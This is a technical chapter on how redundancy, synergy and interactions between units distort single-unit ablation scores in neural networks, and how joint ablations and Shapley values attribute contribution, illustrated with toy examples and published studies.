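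## Redundancy between units

A unit can score zero either because the network doesn't use it or because the network uses it but also has a substitute, and you can't distinguish the two cases from a single ablation. So the fourth premise behind ranking unit 12 above unit 6, that little damage means little contribution, can be false.

### Duplicates, thin spreads, backups and synergy

Amjad and colleagues describe a pair of duplicate units, which have the same output on every input. Either could replace the other if the next layer's weights were changed to match. Without that change, silencing one duplicate weakens the signal, and the network still performs well only if the remaining signal is strong enough.

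A contribution can also be spread over many units. Suppose 60 points of accuracy depend equally on 10,000 units whose effects add up. Silencing one unit lowers accuracy by 0.006 points, which is less than one image in a test set of 10,000. The score is correct but too small to measure, so every unit looks useless until someone silences a few hundred at once.

A backup unit contributes little while another unit works and takes over when that unit is gone. Mueller points out that an experimenter will find a backup only after ablating the unit it replaces. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small are backups of this kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that silencing a group of heads together with their backups did almost twice the damage predicted from the separate ablations (1.30 against 0.67).

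In synergy, units matter only together. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units that can each be on or off. An image belongs to class A if exactly one unit is on, and to class B otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the state of one unit gives no information about the class, but the states of both determine it.

Ablation scores underrate the duplicate units, while measures of activity underrate the synergistic pair. Each duplicate may carry full information about the class, so mutual information ranks both highly even if silencing either one doesn't hurt performance. Each unit of the synergistic pair has zero mutual information with the class, yet silencing either one reduces the network to guessing.

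### The interaction of two units

Let $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ be the damage from silencing units $i$ and $j$ separately, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the damage from silencing both. Their interaction is

$$I(i,j) = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j.$$

It is zero when the joint damage equals the sum of the separate damages, positive when the joint damage is larger, and negative when the joint damage is smaller.

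A hypothetical network has three units and scores 100 points. It keeps 60 of them if at least one of units 1 and 2 works, and the other 40 if unit 3 works.

| Silenced | Points left | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 60 | 40 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Units 1 and 3 | 60 | 40 |
| Units 2 and 3 | 60 | 40 |
| All three | 0 | 100 |

The interaction of units 1 and 2 is $60 - 0 - 0 = 60$, and the other two pairs have an interaction of zero. The single scores add up to only 40, so 60 points are not credited to any unit. Deleting every unit with a score of zero would lose those 60 points.

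If the 60 points instead require both unit 1 and unit 2, silencing either one removes all 60, and so does silencing both, so the interaction is $60 - 60 - 60 = -60$. The single scores are now 60, 60 and 40. They add up to 160 points, though the network has only 100, because units 1 and 2 each get full credit for the 60 points they produce together. Shapley values address the separate problem of dividing those 60 points between the two units.

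*ApproxBrain* reports a nearly pure case of this second error in a simulated walking circuit. Two neurons in the circuit have an interaction of −0.89, because removing either one destroys the behaviour and then removing the other adds almost nothing. The interaction was exactly zero for 24 random pairs elsewhere in the network, but only because removing those neurons changed nothing, so an interaction of zero doesn't show that either unit matters.

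The digit network must also contain negative interactions, because its five reported single-unit drops add up to 2.9 points more than it had to lose. The interactions among those five units therefore total −2.9 points or lower.

"In total" includes more than pairs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the damage from silencing a group $C$ is the sum of the single damages plus one interaction for every subset $T$ of two or more members:

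$$\Delta_C = \sum_{i \in C} \Delta_i + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

If any one of three units is enough to keep 60 points, silencing one or two of them causes no loss. All the single damages and pairwise interactions are zero, and the whole loss appears only in the three-way interaction, which pairwise tests would miss. A group of 12 units has 66 pairs but 4,083 interactions among two or more units.

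The word "redundancy" sometimes refers to a negative interaction. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes silencing 20 pairs of features in a model of gene activity in cells and measuring the effect on later features. The median ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects was 0.74, which the paper calls redundancy. Here the word means that the two ablations disturb much the same things, so the second adds less than it would alone. By the formula above, that is a negative interaction, the same sign as for two units that are both required.

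### Pairs of units in the digit network

Meyes and colleagues silenced pairs of units in the first hidden layer and looked for images that the network classified correctly with either unit silenced but incorrectly with both silenced. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by the most for units 4 and 16. Silencing unit 12 alone lowered accuracy on the digit 6 by about 30 points, while silencing unit 19 alone harmed almost only the 1s. Yet for more than half of all 6s, the network failed only when both units were silenced. Unit 19 evidently helps with 6s as well, though silencing it alone hardly shows this.

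Counting images in this way can reveal redundancy that the formula misses. Suppose a class has 100 images. The network starts to misclassify 20 of them only when both units are silent, and 20 others whenever either unit is silent. Ablating either unit alone lowers accuracy on the class by 20 points, and ablating both lowers it by 40. The units are redundant on the first 20 images, but the network needs both for the other 20, so the two effects cancel and the interaction is zero.

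Silencing two units together can also improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate improvements. Silencing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 for the separate ablations. Meyes and colleagues describe only the most striking pairs, so it is unclear how common large interactions are among the layer's 190 pairs.

When silencing two units together does more damage than the sum of silencing each alone, the units may represent the same features. But accuracy can also produce an interaction between units that have nothing in common. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 4 logits, and two unrelated units each add 3 logits to that lead. Silencing either one cuts the lead to 1, and the answer is still right. Silencing both cuts it to −2, and the answer is wrong. If the lead had started at 2, silencing either unit would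 have made the answer wrong, and silencing the other as well would not have lowered accuracy further. The effects on the lead add up exactly in both cases, but accuracy shows a positive interaction in the first and a negative one in the second. Computing interactions on the logits as well as on accuracy would show which ones come from the cut-off between right and wrong.

This probably explains a seemingly contradictory result from Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* Three small language models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the first step. This often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

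- In 28 cases, copying all 12 activations made the model prefer the first-step answer. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone.
- Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction above the threshold for noise. A simple sum of single effects, scaled down by about a fifth, fitted the effects of the subsets well.

If the neurons' effects roughly add up and the group's total effect is much larger than it needs to be, separate subsets of the group will each have a large enough effect, even if no neuron duplicates another. Consistent with this, two such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results, and so calls this comparison exploratory. There may also be interactions too small to distinguish from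 rounding error.

Accuracy that survives a joint ablation is weak evidence of redundancy for similar reasons. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports silencing 15 features that each respond to a particular name, in a model tasked with naming who receives something. The model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly, and the paper infers that the model has redundant pathways. But the right name led by 3.71 logits before the ablations, so the lead could shrink a lot before answers changed. Each feature also matters mainly on prompts containing its own name, where silencing it lowers the lead by 0.67 logits on average. Averaging over all the prompts dilutes that effect, and the lead fell only to 3.33.

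### Silencing a unit and restoring it

Testing every pair in a layer of 500 units takes 124,750 joint ablations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues analyse a comparison that takes only two tests per component, one noising and one denoising. In the three-unit network, the results would be:

| Unit | Points lost when only this unit is silent | Points gained when only this unit works |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, if unit 1 or unit 2 is enough | 0 | 60 |
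| Unit 1, if units 1 and 2 are both required | 60 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 40 | 40 |

A gap between the columns shows that the unit's effect depends on the rest of the network. It doesn't show which other units are involved, and opposite interactions can cancel, as they can within a pair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the second column from the first, so redundancy gives a negative number here, whereas it gives a positive one in the formula for pairs.

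They ranked all the attention heads of several language models both ways. In GPT-2 small, the rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.996) on a grammar task where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word. On the names task, with a corruption that changes more of the prompt, the correlation was 0.509. In GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. They also prove that the interaction is small if the corruption barely changes the activations. A close match between the rankings may therefore result from similar prompts rather than independent heads.

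Automatic searches often fail to find both members of a redundant pair. Suppose a search removes components one by one and keeps those whose removal harms performance. If it tests unit 1 first, it discards it, because unit 2 compensates for the loss. It then keeps unit 2, which has become essential. If it starts with unit 2, it keeps unit 1 instead. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes this behaviour in a toy transformer with two attention heads, either of which is enough on its own. Noising with a step-by-step search recovers one of the two heads, and a gradient estimate made with both heads in place misses both. When the two heads' effects simply add up, noising recovers both.

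### Silencing units cumulatively

Amjad and colleagues ranked the units, then silenced them in increasingly large groups, because silencing one unit in a network with spare capacity often does too little damage to be informative.

The resulting curves can separate inactive units from redundant ones. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of the 250 units were active. Silencing those 70 made classification impossible, while silencing the other 180 had a negligible effect, so most of the layer was unused. The fourth layer needed only 100 of its 500 units but failed only after losing about 250 of the most informative ones, which suggests redundancy.

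They also have a theoretical reason to expect more redundancy in later layers. Each layer computes its output only from the layer before it, so a whole layer can't contain more information about the class than the previous one. But the individual units of their digit networks become more informative with depth, so their information must overlap more.

A ranking based on single units can still fail when units are synergistic. If two units determine the class only together, both would rank last, so silencing the least informative units first would remove them immediately. Amjad and colleagues believe this explains why their ranking did little better than a random order in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, where units varied a lot but individually carried little information about the class.

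Others have tried to measure synergy and redundancy directly by dividing the information that two components carry jointly into a part that both carry, a part that only one carries, and a part that exists only in the combination. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads by this method and then adds random noise to a quarter of them. Disturbing the most synergistic heads harmed performance on mathematics problems more than disturbing random heads, and disturbing the most redundant heads harmed it least. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a general pattern in which synergistic information collapses sharply while redundant codes degrade gracefully. Disturbing a redundant head should therefore have a small effect in such a test even if the information it carries is vital.

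Ablating more units does not always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and lowered the logit difference on the names task by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads of the names circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Some of the other heads evidently reduce the logit difference once the circuit is gone, so a cumulative ablation curve can show it rising again as more heads are replaced.

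Meyes and colleagues tested larger groups in VGG-19, an image network with 16 convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. They silenced groups of filters with similar weights, a sensible way to silence duplicates together. In some layers, silencing 25% of the filters did considerably more damage than silencing 10%. In another layer the damage was almost the same, and they suggest that other filters hold the same features as the silenced ones.

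They then retrained the damaged network. After they silenced a quarter of the filters in either of the two most sensitive layers, one pass through the training images brought the network within one percentage point of its original top-five accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's top five answers). Even with about 80% of a layer's filters gone, the retrained network came within four points. This shows how well the remaining filters can learn to do the job, but not whether they were already doing it. A network can fail badly when it loses a unit, even if retraining would easily replace that unit.

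### Why wide layers have more spare units

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) investigated why widening a network rarely makes it less accurate. They distinguish prunable units, which the network can lose with little change in its output, from redundant units, whose activations are weighted sums of other units' activations in the same layer. A unit can be prunable without being redundant, since the next layer may ignore it.

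They also argue, more surprisingly, that a redundant unit need not be prunable. Suppose the next layer needs a signal $u$, and two duplicate units both output $u$. If the next layer gives them weights of 5.5 and −4.5, it receives $5.5u - 4.5u = u$. Silencing the first duplicate leaves $-4.5u$, and silencing the second leaves $5.5u$. Silencing both leaves zero, which is closer to $u$ than either of those values. Single ablations would therefore make both copies look indispensable. The example is artificial, but it shows that duplicate activations alone don't guarantee a small ablation score.

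To see how prunability and redundancy change with width, Casper and colleagues trained the same designs at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their normal width. They measured prunability by silencing random units until a fifth of the network's answers changed, and redundancy by counting how many units a layer could lose with the rest still accounting for 95% of the variation in its activations.

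The number of spare units usually grew faster than the network. In networks trained on ImageNet, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86 on average. At the lower rate, a network with 16 times as many units would have about 98 times as many prunable ones. The number of redundant units grew by a factor of 1.79 to 2.20 per doubling, so it did not always outpace the network. The number of useful units also grew, but more slowly.

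The size of the starting weights affects which kind of spare unit appears. Widening AlexNet mostly added prunable units when training started from small random weights, while larger starting weights led to more redundant units. Spare units also became more numerous in networks that had memorised randomly labelled images, so having them does not show that a network has learned something general.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that almost any large enough sample of a layer's units performs about as well as the whole layer. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept the weights fixed, and trained a new classifier for another task on a random selection of units from the last hidden layer. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 20% of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained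 on all of them.

They define diffused redundancy as the share of units that one can discard at random and still keep a chosen fraction of full performance. If $n$ is the number of units and $f_\delta$ the smallest number that keeps, on average, a fraction $\delta$ of it, then

$$\text{DR} = 1 - \frac{f_\delta}{n}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, the results for three of their networks were:

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
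|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

ResNet-50 can spare nine tenths of the layer's units when it has to tell apart ten kinds of object, but only a fifth when it has to tell apart flowers. Whether a unit is redundant therefore depends on the task. The figures are approximate because Nanda and colleagues tried a few sample sizes, with five random selections of each.

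Two further results suggest width is the main cause of the redundancy. When Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with only eight units in the last hidden layer, nearly all the redundancy disappeared. Training methods intended to make units less alike, or less dependent on one another, hardly changed it. They also compared random units with the directions in which the layer's activations vary most. Once the sample exceeded about 20% of the layer, random units did about as well as the same number of these directions, so a random sample of that size captures most of the useful variation.

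Dropping units reduced accuracy mostly in a few classes. Nanda and colleagues measured the inequality between class accuracies with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every class has the same accuracy. The coefficient rose as they dropped more units, for every network and dataset. Even when a network can lose 90% of a layer's units with little effect on its overall accuracy, its accuracy on those few classes may drop much more.

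Diffused redundancy is measured by training a new classifier on each random selection of units, so it describes the information in a layer. An ablation instead keeps the later layers' old weights, which fit the full set of units. The digit network's small first hidden layer probably has little diffused redundancy, so its single ablation scores should be more informative than those of a wide layer.

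### Ablating a direction instead of a unit

Someone who wants to know whether a network uses a thinly spread feature can remove the feature from the layer's whole output. In a language model, each unit of a layer adds its own list of numbers, $w_i$, to the layer's output, multiplied by its activation $a_i$. The output is the sum $h = \sum_i a_i w_i$. If a feature corresponds to a direction $d$ of length 1, then

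$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\, d, \qquad \text{where} \quad d \cdot h = \sum_i a_i\, (d \cdot w_i).$$

The new output $h'$ has no component along the direction $d$, whichever units contributed to it. Suppose 100 units each contribute 0.1 to the feature, for a total of 10. Silencing one unit leaves 9.9, a change that will hardly affect the next layer, while removing the direction leaves zero.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, reports an example from a language model with 125 million parameters. Some of its units compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B", which makes them easier to interpret than ordinary units. One unit in the first layer separates very common words and punctuation from words with more specific content. Silencing it changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats (units of error on a natural-log scale). Removing the unit's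 direction from the layer's output raised the error 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length. For a unit that tracks sentence boundaries, the factor was 228. Oskin concludes that silencing units in a redundant network systematically understates their importance.

Larger ablations in the same model also showed redundancy. Silencing the logical units in every layer at once raised the error by 5.16 nats, while the increases from silencing them one layer at a time added up to about 3.5 nats. But silencing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised the error by 4.63 nats, so much of the joint damage was not specific to the logical units.

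The direction test has a weak baseline. A random direction in an output of 768 numbers usually carries very little, so even a modest effect can be many times larger than the baseline. A direction with as much variation as the tested one would be a stricter comparison. The damage was also only 1.6 times as large at the common words as elsewhere, so the direction seems to serve other purposes too. Some overlap is unavoidable, because each of these layers has 3,072 units writing to 768 numbers, and at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. Removing one direction therefore removes part of what many unrelated units contribute.

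The test also assumes that the feature lies along a single direction and that the experimenter has found it. If the feature needs two directions, removing one may leave enough information for the network to use the feature. Setting the component along $d$ to zero can also be as abnormal as setting a usually active unit to zero.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes safeguards for some of these problems. Apart from a control, the study ablates only directions that have passed a separate validation test, and it removes them at every layer so that later layers can't write them back. The control is a direction that failed validation. If ablating it also changed the model's behaviour, the ablation would probably be disturbing the model in some general way.

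Some researchers add a direction instead of removing it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that silencing one sparse autoencoder feature rarely changed behaviour that the researchers knew was tied to it, presumably because other features carried the same signal. They therefore strengthened the feature and checked whether the behaviour appeared. Other features can't mask this effect, but the test shows only that the feature can produce the behaviour, not that the model normally relies on it.

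Neither test ranks units. The 148-fold loss reflects everything the layer writes in that direction, and the unit that led Oskin to the direction may supply only a small part of that output.

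## Joint ablation and Shapley values

Single ablations give units 1 and 2 of the three-unit network a score of zero each, although silencing both removes 60 of the 100 points. Silencing every combination of units would reveal any such group, whatever its size. But each unit can be working or silent, so $N$ units have $2^N$ combinations. Three units have 8, the 20 units in the first hidden layer of the digit network have 1,048,576, and 704 units would have about $10^{212}$.

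Testing every combination of units would also produce a score for each combination, when the aim is a score for each unit. The Shapley value converts the combination scores into unit scores.

### Definition and worked example

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players earn together. In a neural network, the players are the units and the earnings are the network's score. Write $v(S)$ for the score when only the units in the set $S$ work. Suppose that all units start silent and the experimenter switches them on one by one. Each unit gets credit for the change in the score when it comes on. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all $N!$ possible orders:

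$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P_i(R)$ is the set of units that come on before unit $i$ in the order $R$. The three-unit network has six orders:

| Order | Credit to unit 1 | Credit to unit 2 | Credit to unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
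| 3, 1, 2 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The Shapley values are 30, 30 and 40, while the single-ablation scores were 0, 0 and 40.

Many orders have the same units coming on before unit $i$, and grouping them gives an equivalent formula:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \text{ without } i}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

For unit 1, the four possible sets $S$ are the empty set, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. Switching unit 1 on adds 60, 0, 60 and 0 points, respectively. The terms for the two one-member sets count half, so the value is $(60 + 0 + 30 + 0)/3 = 30$. Ablating a single unit measures only the last of these terms, where every other unit is on.

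The Shapley value also equals the single-ablation score plus an equal share of every interaction that the unit takes part in:

$$\phi_i = \Delta_i + \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\ge 2}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

Unit 1 has a single-ablation score of 0 and an interaction of 60 with unit 2, so its Shapley value is $0 + 60/2 = 30$. If the 60 points required both units, unit 1's single-ablation score would be 60 and the interaction would be −60, so its Shapley value would still be $60 - 60/2 = 30$. The Shapley value corrects the single-ablation score in both cases, but it is the same whether either unit is enough on its own or both are needed.

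### The four axioms

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score that satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the values of all units add up to the score that the whole network achieves.
- **Symmetry:** two units that add the same amount to every combination get the same value.
- **Null player:** a unit that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two other scores, each unit's value is the sum of its values for those two.

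Efficiency needs a correction when a fully silenced network doesn't score zero. The digit network would output ten zeros for every image if all 20 units of its first hidden layer were silent, and would get about 10% right by guessing. The Shapley values of the 20 units would therefore add up to about 85 points, not 94.6. *TopoSHAP* (2026), a method for networks that process graph-like data, subtracts the model's output for an empty input as the baseline. It also uses the axioms to check the code, since a part that the model never uses must get exactly zero.

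### Estimating the value from sampled orders

With more than a few dozen units, there are too many combinations to evaluate. Researchers draw orders at random and average each unit's credit across them. Each order requires at most $N$ ablated networks, because each step adds or removes one unit. The estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. Unit 1 in the example gets 60 points in half of the orders and nothing in the rest, so its credit has a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of its estimated Shapley value is therefore 3 points with 100 orders and about 1 point with 1,000.

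Sampling worked well in a study with few enough regions to check it against every combination. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which have 256 combinations. Shapley values from 100 sampled orders had rank correlations of 0.98 (left) and 0.95 (right) with those from all 256 combinations.

Alon Keinan, Claus Hilgetag, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues introduced the Shapley value to lesion studies in 2004, in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*. Their method is called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, and in 2006 they published the version that samples orders. Kaufman and colleagues later applied the analysis to 23 stroke patients who had tried to mark the middle of a line, and found that four of the 11 brain regions tested were pivotal.

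### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single and joint lesions in the Space Invaders network, which an evolutionary algorithm had produced by adding and removing neurons and connections over many generations. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons encode two successive frames of the game, and six output neurons represent the six possible actions. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 orders of the connections, which gave about 70,000 combinations, and had the network play 16 games with each combination.

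Single lesions ranked input neurons −1 and −9 as the most important, and silencing neuron −5 or neuron 4 improved the score. Neuron 0 seemed nearly irrelevant when silenced alone. The Shapley values ranked neuron 0 first and were clearly negative for input neuron −4, which had not stood out in the single lesions. Both methods ranked neuron 0's connection to itself first among connections, but only the Shapley values showed that the connection from −4 to 0 was harmful on average.

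The network's activity explains how the two connections interact. Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. The signal from −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the loop, neuron 0 became overactive, the network kept choosing to do nothing, and the score collapsed. When they also cut the connection from −4, neuron 0 stayed quiet and the score recovered. Cutting only the connection from −4 did no harm. This reproduces the Sprague effect with two connections, and single ablations can't reveal it because the recovery appears only when both are cut.

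Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave biased results. This is convincing for the two connections but less clear for neuron 0 itself. Silencing the neuron removes the loop and the signal from −4 together, which the mechanism predicts should be harmless, and it was. Neuron 0's high Shapley value must therefore come from combinations in which other neurons are silent too. The single lesion correctly measured that the intact network loses almost nothing without neuron 0, while the Shapley value measures what the neuron adds on average across networks with all sorts of damage.

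A second measurement can make a single-lesion ranking look better supported than it is. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activity. Lesions that changed these correlations more also lowered the score more, but the size of the change was unrelated to the Shapley values. The agreement with single lesions is expected because both measurements are made by removing one element from the intact network.

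They also point out that a neuron's Shapley value doesn't show what the neuron computes. They found the explanation by looking at the activity of the few neurons the analysis had picked out.

### Lesion methods tested against a known answer

Zavaglia and colleagues also tested Shapley analysis on their invented brain functions. Each function depended on one or two of 41 areas, and the lesions came from 581 real stroke patients.

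The simplest functions treated each area as either intact or damaged. With two areas, a function could require both to be intact (the paper calls this synergy) or fail only if both were damaged (redundancy). In a third kind, mutual inhibition, the function worked if both areas were intact or both were damaged, much as in Sprague's cats. In the graded versions, the score depended on how much of each area was intact.

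The researchers compared four methods. Two examined each area separately, either by comparing patients with and without damage there or by correlating damage with the score. The third trained a model to predict scores from all areas together, then measured how much worse its predictions became without each area. The fourth was Shapley analysis. The table leaves out the correlation method, which did worse than the comparison of patients in all these cases. The first number in each cell is accuracy, the percentage of areas correctly classified as involved or not involved. The second is the percentage of credit that went to the wrong areas.

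| Invented function | Comparing patients, area by area | Prediction without the area | Shapley analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area, intact or damaged | 48 / 88 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Two areas, both needed | 35 / 86 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Two areas, either enough | 47 / 86 | 98 / 1 | 93 / 12 |
| One area, graded | 46 / 87 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 7 |
| Two areas, graded, both needed | 33 / 87 | 53 / 8 | 59 / 18 |
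| Two areas, graded, average of the two | 33 / 87 | 52 / 9 | 64 / 19 |
| Two areas, graded, mutual inhibition | 45 / 89 | 79 / 17 | 94 / 21 |

The methods that use all areas together did far better. Correcting the area-by-area comparison for lesion size raised its accuracy from 48% to 71% in the first row, still well below the joint methods. But the joint methods were also less accurate when the function was graded and involved two areas. They gave most of the credit to the right areas but small amounts to many others.

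Of the two joint methods, Shapley analysis was more accurate when the scores were noisy. When Zavaglia and colleagues altered a tenth of the scores in the case where either part alone is enough, Shapley analysis misplaced 23% of the credit and the prediction method misplaced 95%. When they altered half of the scores, the figures were 53% and 96%.

Some features of the test favour the joint methods. Each invented function follows the borders of the same 41 areas that the methods use, and real functions probably don't. Most of these analyses make predictions with a regression tree, which is designed to find rules like an all-or-nothing function of one area. For the two joint methods, the researchers also trained the algorithm in two or three ways and kept the most accurate results. If accuracy means agreement with the known answer, nobody could do that with real patients. Moore and colleagues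 simulated functions in small spheres that ignored such borders, and found that neither a joint method nor voxel-by-voxel analysis was clearly better.

Shapley analysis of patients also depends heavily on prediction. Forty-one areas have about two trillion combinations, and 581 patients can supply only a few hundred, so a trained model has to predict the rest. In the earlier study with eight regions, patients had only 37 of the 256 possible lesion patterns on the left and 40 on the right. The model's predictions were within three points of a patient's true score on a stroke scale about 54% of the time, against about 35% by chance. When the researchers trained the model on the exact extent of the damage instead of a damaged-or-intact label, the new Shapley values had rank correlations of −0.21 and −0.05 with the old ones. With only eight regions these correlations are imprecise, but they are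 not evidence that the two rankings agree. In an artificial network, the experimenter can run any combination instead of predicting its result.

### Neuron Shapley

In machine learning, Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the method to Inception-v3, an image network with 17,216 filters. They replaced a silenced filter's output with its mean over a set of images. To make the calculation feasible, they added two shortcuts to the sampling of orders:

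- They started each order from the full network and removed filters one at a time. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, they treated the network as dead and gave the remaining filters no credit for that order.
- They kept a range of plausible values for each filter and continued sampling only those filters that might or might not belong to the top 100.

On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples for most filters from about 100,000 to under 10,000. The resulting Shapley values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

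Removing the ten Inception-v3 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered test accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters for single classes, such as carousels and zebras, after excluding the 20% of filters that mattered most overall. For the four classes they present, removing the top filters by Shapley value hurt performance on the class more than removing the top filters by single ablation, weight size or strength of response.

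This is the most direct evidence that the extra computation gives information that single ablations don't. The test favors the Shapley value, though, because it removes many filters together, and the Shapley value averages over such removals, while a single ablation measures the loss of one filter from an intact network. Someone who wants to know which one filter's loss would harm the network most would still do better to silence each filter once.

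### Duplicates share the credit

Units 1 and 2 of the three-unit network have Shapley values of 30 points each, so they rank below unit 3, which has 40, although removing both loses more points than removing unit 3. If 100 interchangeable units replaced units 1 and 2, each would get 0.6 points. An engineer who deleted the units with the lowest values would remove all 100 and lose 60 points.

The efficiency axiom requires the values to add up to the network's score, so the substitutes can't each get full credit for the same 60 points. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compare this to an orchestra. Each violinist gets a small value because the others cover for a missing player, but the string section's values add up to a large total. A low value is therefore a reason to look for similar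 units, and the sum over a group is more informative than its members' individual values.

That requires knowing the groups. Fakhar and Hilgetag used a pairwise version of the analysis to find them. They calculated the Shapley value of two elements treated as one player, $\phi_{(ij)}$, and subtracted the value of each element when the other is always silent:

$$J(i,j) = \phi_{(ij)} - \phi_{i \mid j \text{ silent}} - \phi_{j \mid i \text{ silent}}$$

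For units 1 and 2 this is $60 - 60 - 60 = -60$. If both units were required, it would be $60 - 0 - 0 = 60$. A negative number therefore means redundancy, the opposite of the convention for interactions between ablations. Unlike the Shapley values, the index distinguishes substitutes from partners. In the Space Invaders network, the strongest positive index belonged to neuron 0's loop and the connection from −4. The calculation repeats the analysis several times for each pair, so they used only 100 orders and looked only at pairs more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this cut-off affects how many Sprague-like pairs they found.

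### Networks that no input would produce

The Shapley value gives each size of combination equal weight, so on average half of the other units are silent when a unit is tested. No input puts the intact network in such a state, and the later layers were never trained on it. A unit's score may therefore reflect its effect on a network that hardly functions.

Ghorbani and Zou's first shortcut deals with the worst cases by giving no credit once the network has stopped working. Removing a few random filters from Inception-v3 also changes nothing, so most of the credit has to come from combinations in between, where the network is damaged but still works. They replace each removed filter's output with its mean, which should make these networks less abnormal than replacing it with zeros would. Averaging only over combinations that keep, say, 90% of the units would leave the networks closer to the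 intact one, but the values would no longer add up to its score.

This objection matters for explaining how the intact network classifies a picture of a zebra, because damaged networks are only an indirect way to study that, but not for measuring how performance changes as an engineer removes more and more of the network, where the damaged networks are the subject.

The replacement value also matters more than in a single ablation, because each test replaces many parts at once. Pochinkov and colleagues found that when half of a language model's attention neurons were silenced, accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between mean and resampled values. A Shapley value averages over many networks altered this heavily, so studies that use different replacement values may disagree even if they sample the same orders.

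### Class sizes in the Shapley value

The Shapley value divides whatever score the experimenter chooses, and overall accuracy counts large classes more. The additivity axiom offers a convenient remedy. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of class accuracies, so a unit's value for overall accuracy is the same weighted sum of its values for the classes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_c w_c\, \phi_{i,c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the test set. The experimenter can record the accuracy on each class in every ablated network and choose the weights afterwards, without further ablations. Equal weights give the counterpart of the balanced drop. Ghorbani and Zou suggest a similar use for hospitals that can't share patient data. Each hospital could calculate the values on its own test set and report only those.

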